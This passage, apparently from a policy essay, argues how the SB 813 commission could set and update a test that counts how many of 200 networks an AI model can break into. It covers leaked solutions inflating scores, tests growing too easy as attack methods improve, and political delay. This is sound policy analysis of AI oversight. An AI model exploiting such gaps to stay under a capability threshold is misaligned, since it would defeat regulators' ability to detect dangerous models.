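Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". A limit written into a statute would not keep pace. Anthropic released or assessed three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, while the SB 813 commission would have to review its standards only once a year.

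The statute should fix the procedure and let the commission choose the networks and the limit. When the commission replaces old tasks, it should run the old and new sets on the same models so that everyone can see whether the test became easier. Developers would register against the set in force on the day they filed.

Over time a test can become too hard or too easy to pass, and the commission will hear much more about tests that are too hard. Suppose 20 of the 200 networks leak onto the internet and a model learns their solutions in training. If its true success rate on the rest is 10%, it will break into about 38 networks, far over the limit, and its developer will rightly complain at once. But if attackers find a cheap way to make models better at hacking, and the official test doesn't use it, dangerous models will stay under the limit and no developer will have a reason to complain.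 The commission therefore needs to pay someone to look for ways the test has become too easy.

If the commission misses an update, the old minimum should stay in force, and the assigned auditor should be able to use other evidence to find that a model exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, developers could rely indefinitely on a test the commission had neglected. This approach gives the auditor a lot of discretion, which developers will dislike and could challenge in court.

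Political pressure may slow test updates more than technical difficulty does. Europe's plug-in hybrid test illustrates the risk, and a state commission that depends on a governor for appointments could also put off a correction. The legislature can make delay harder by requiring the commission to publish, before each vote, how every recent model would score under the old test and the proposed one.
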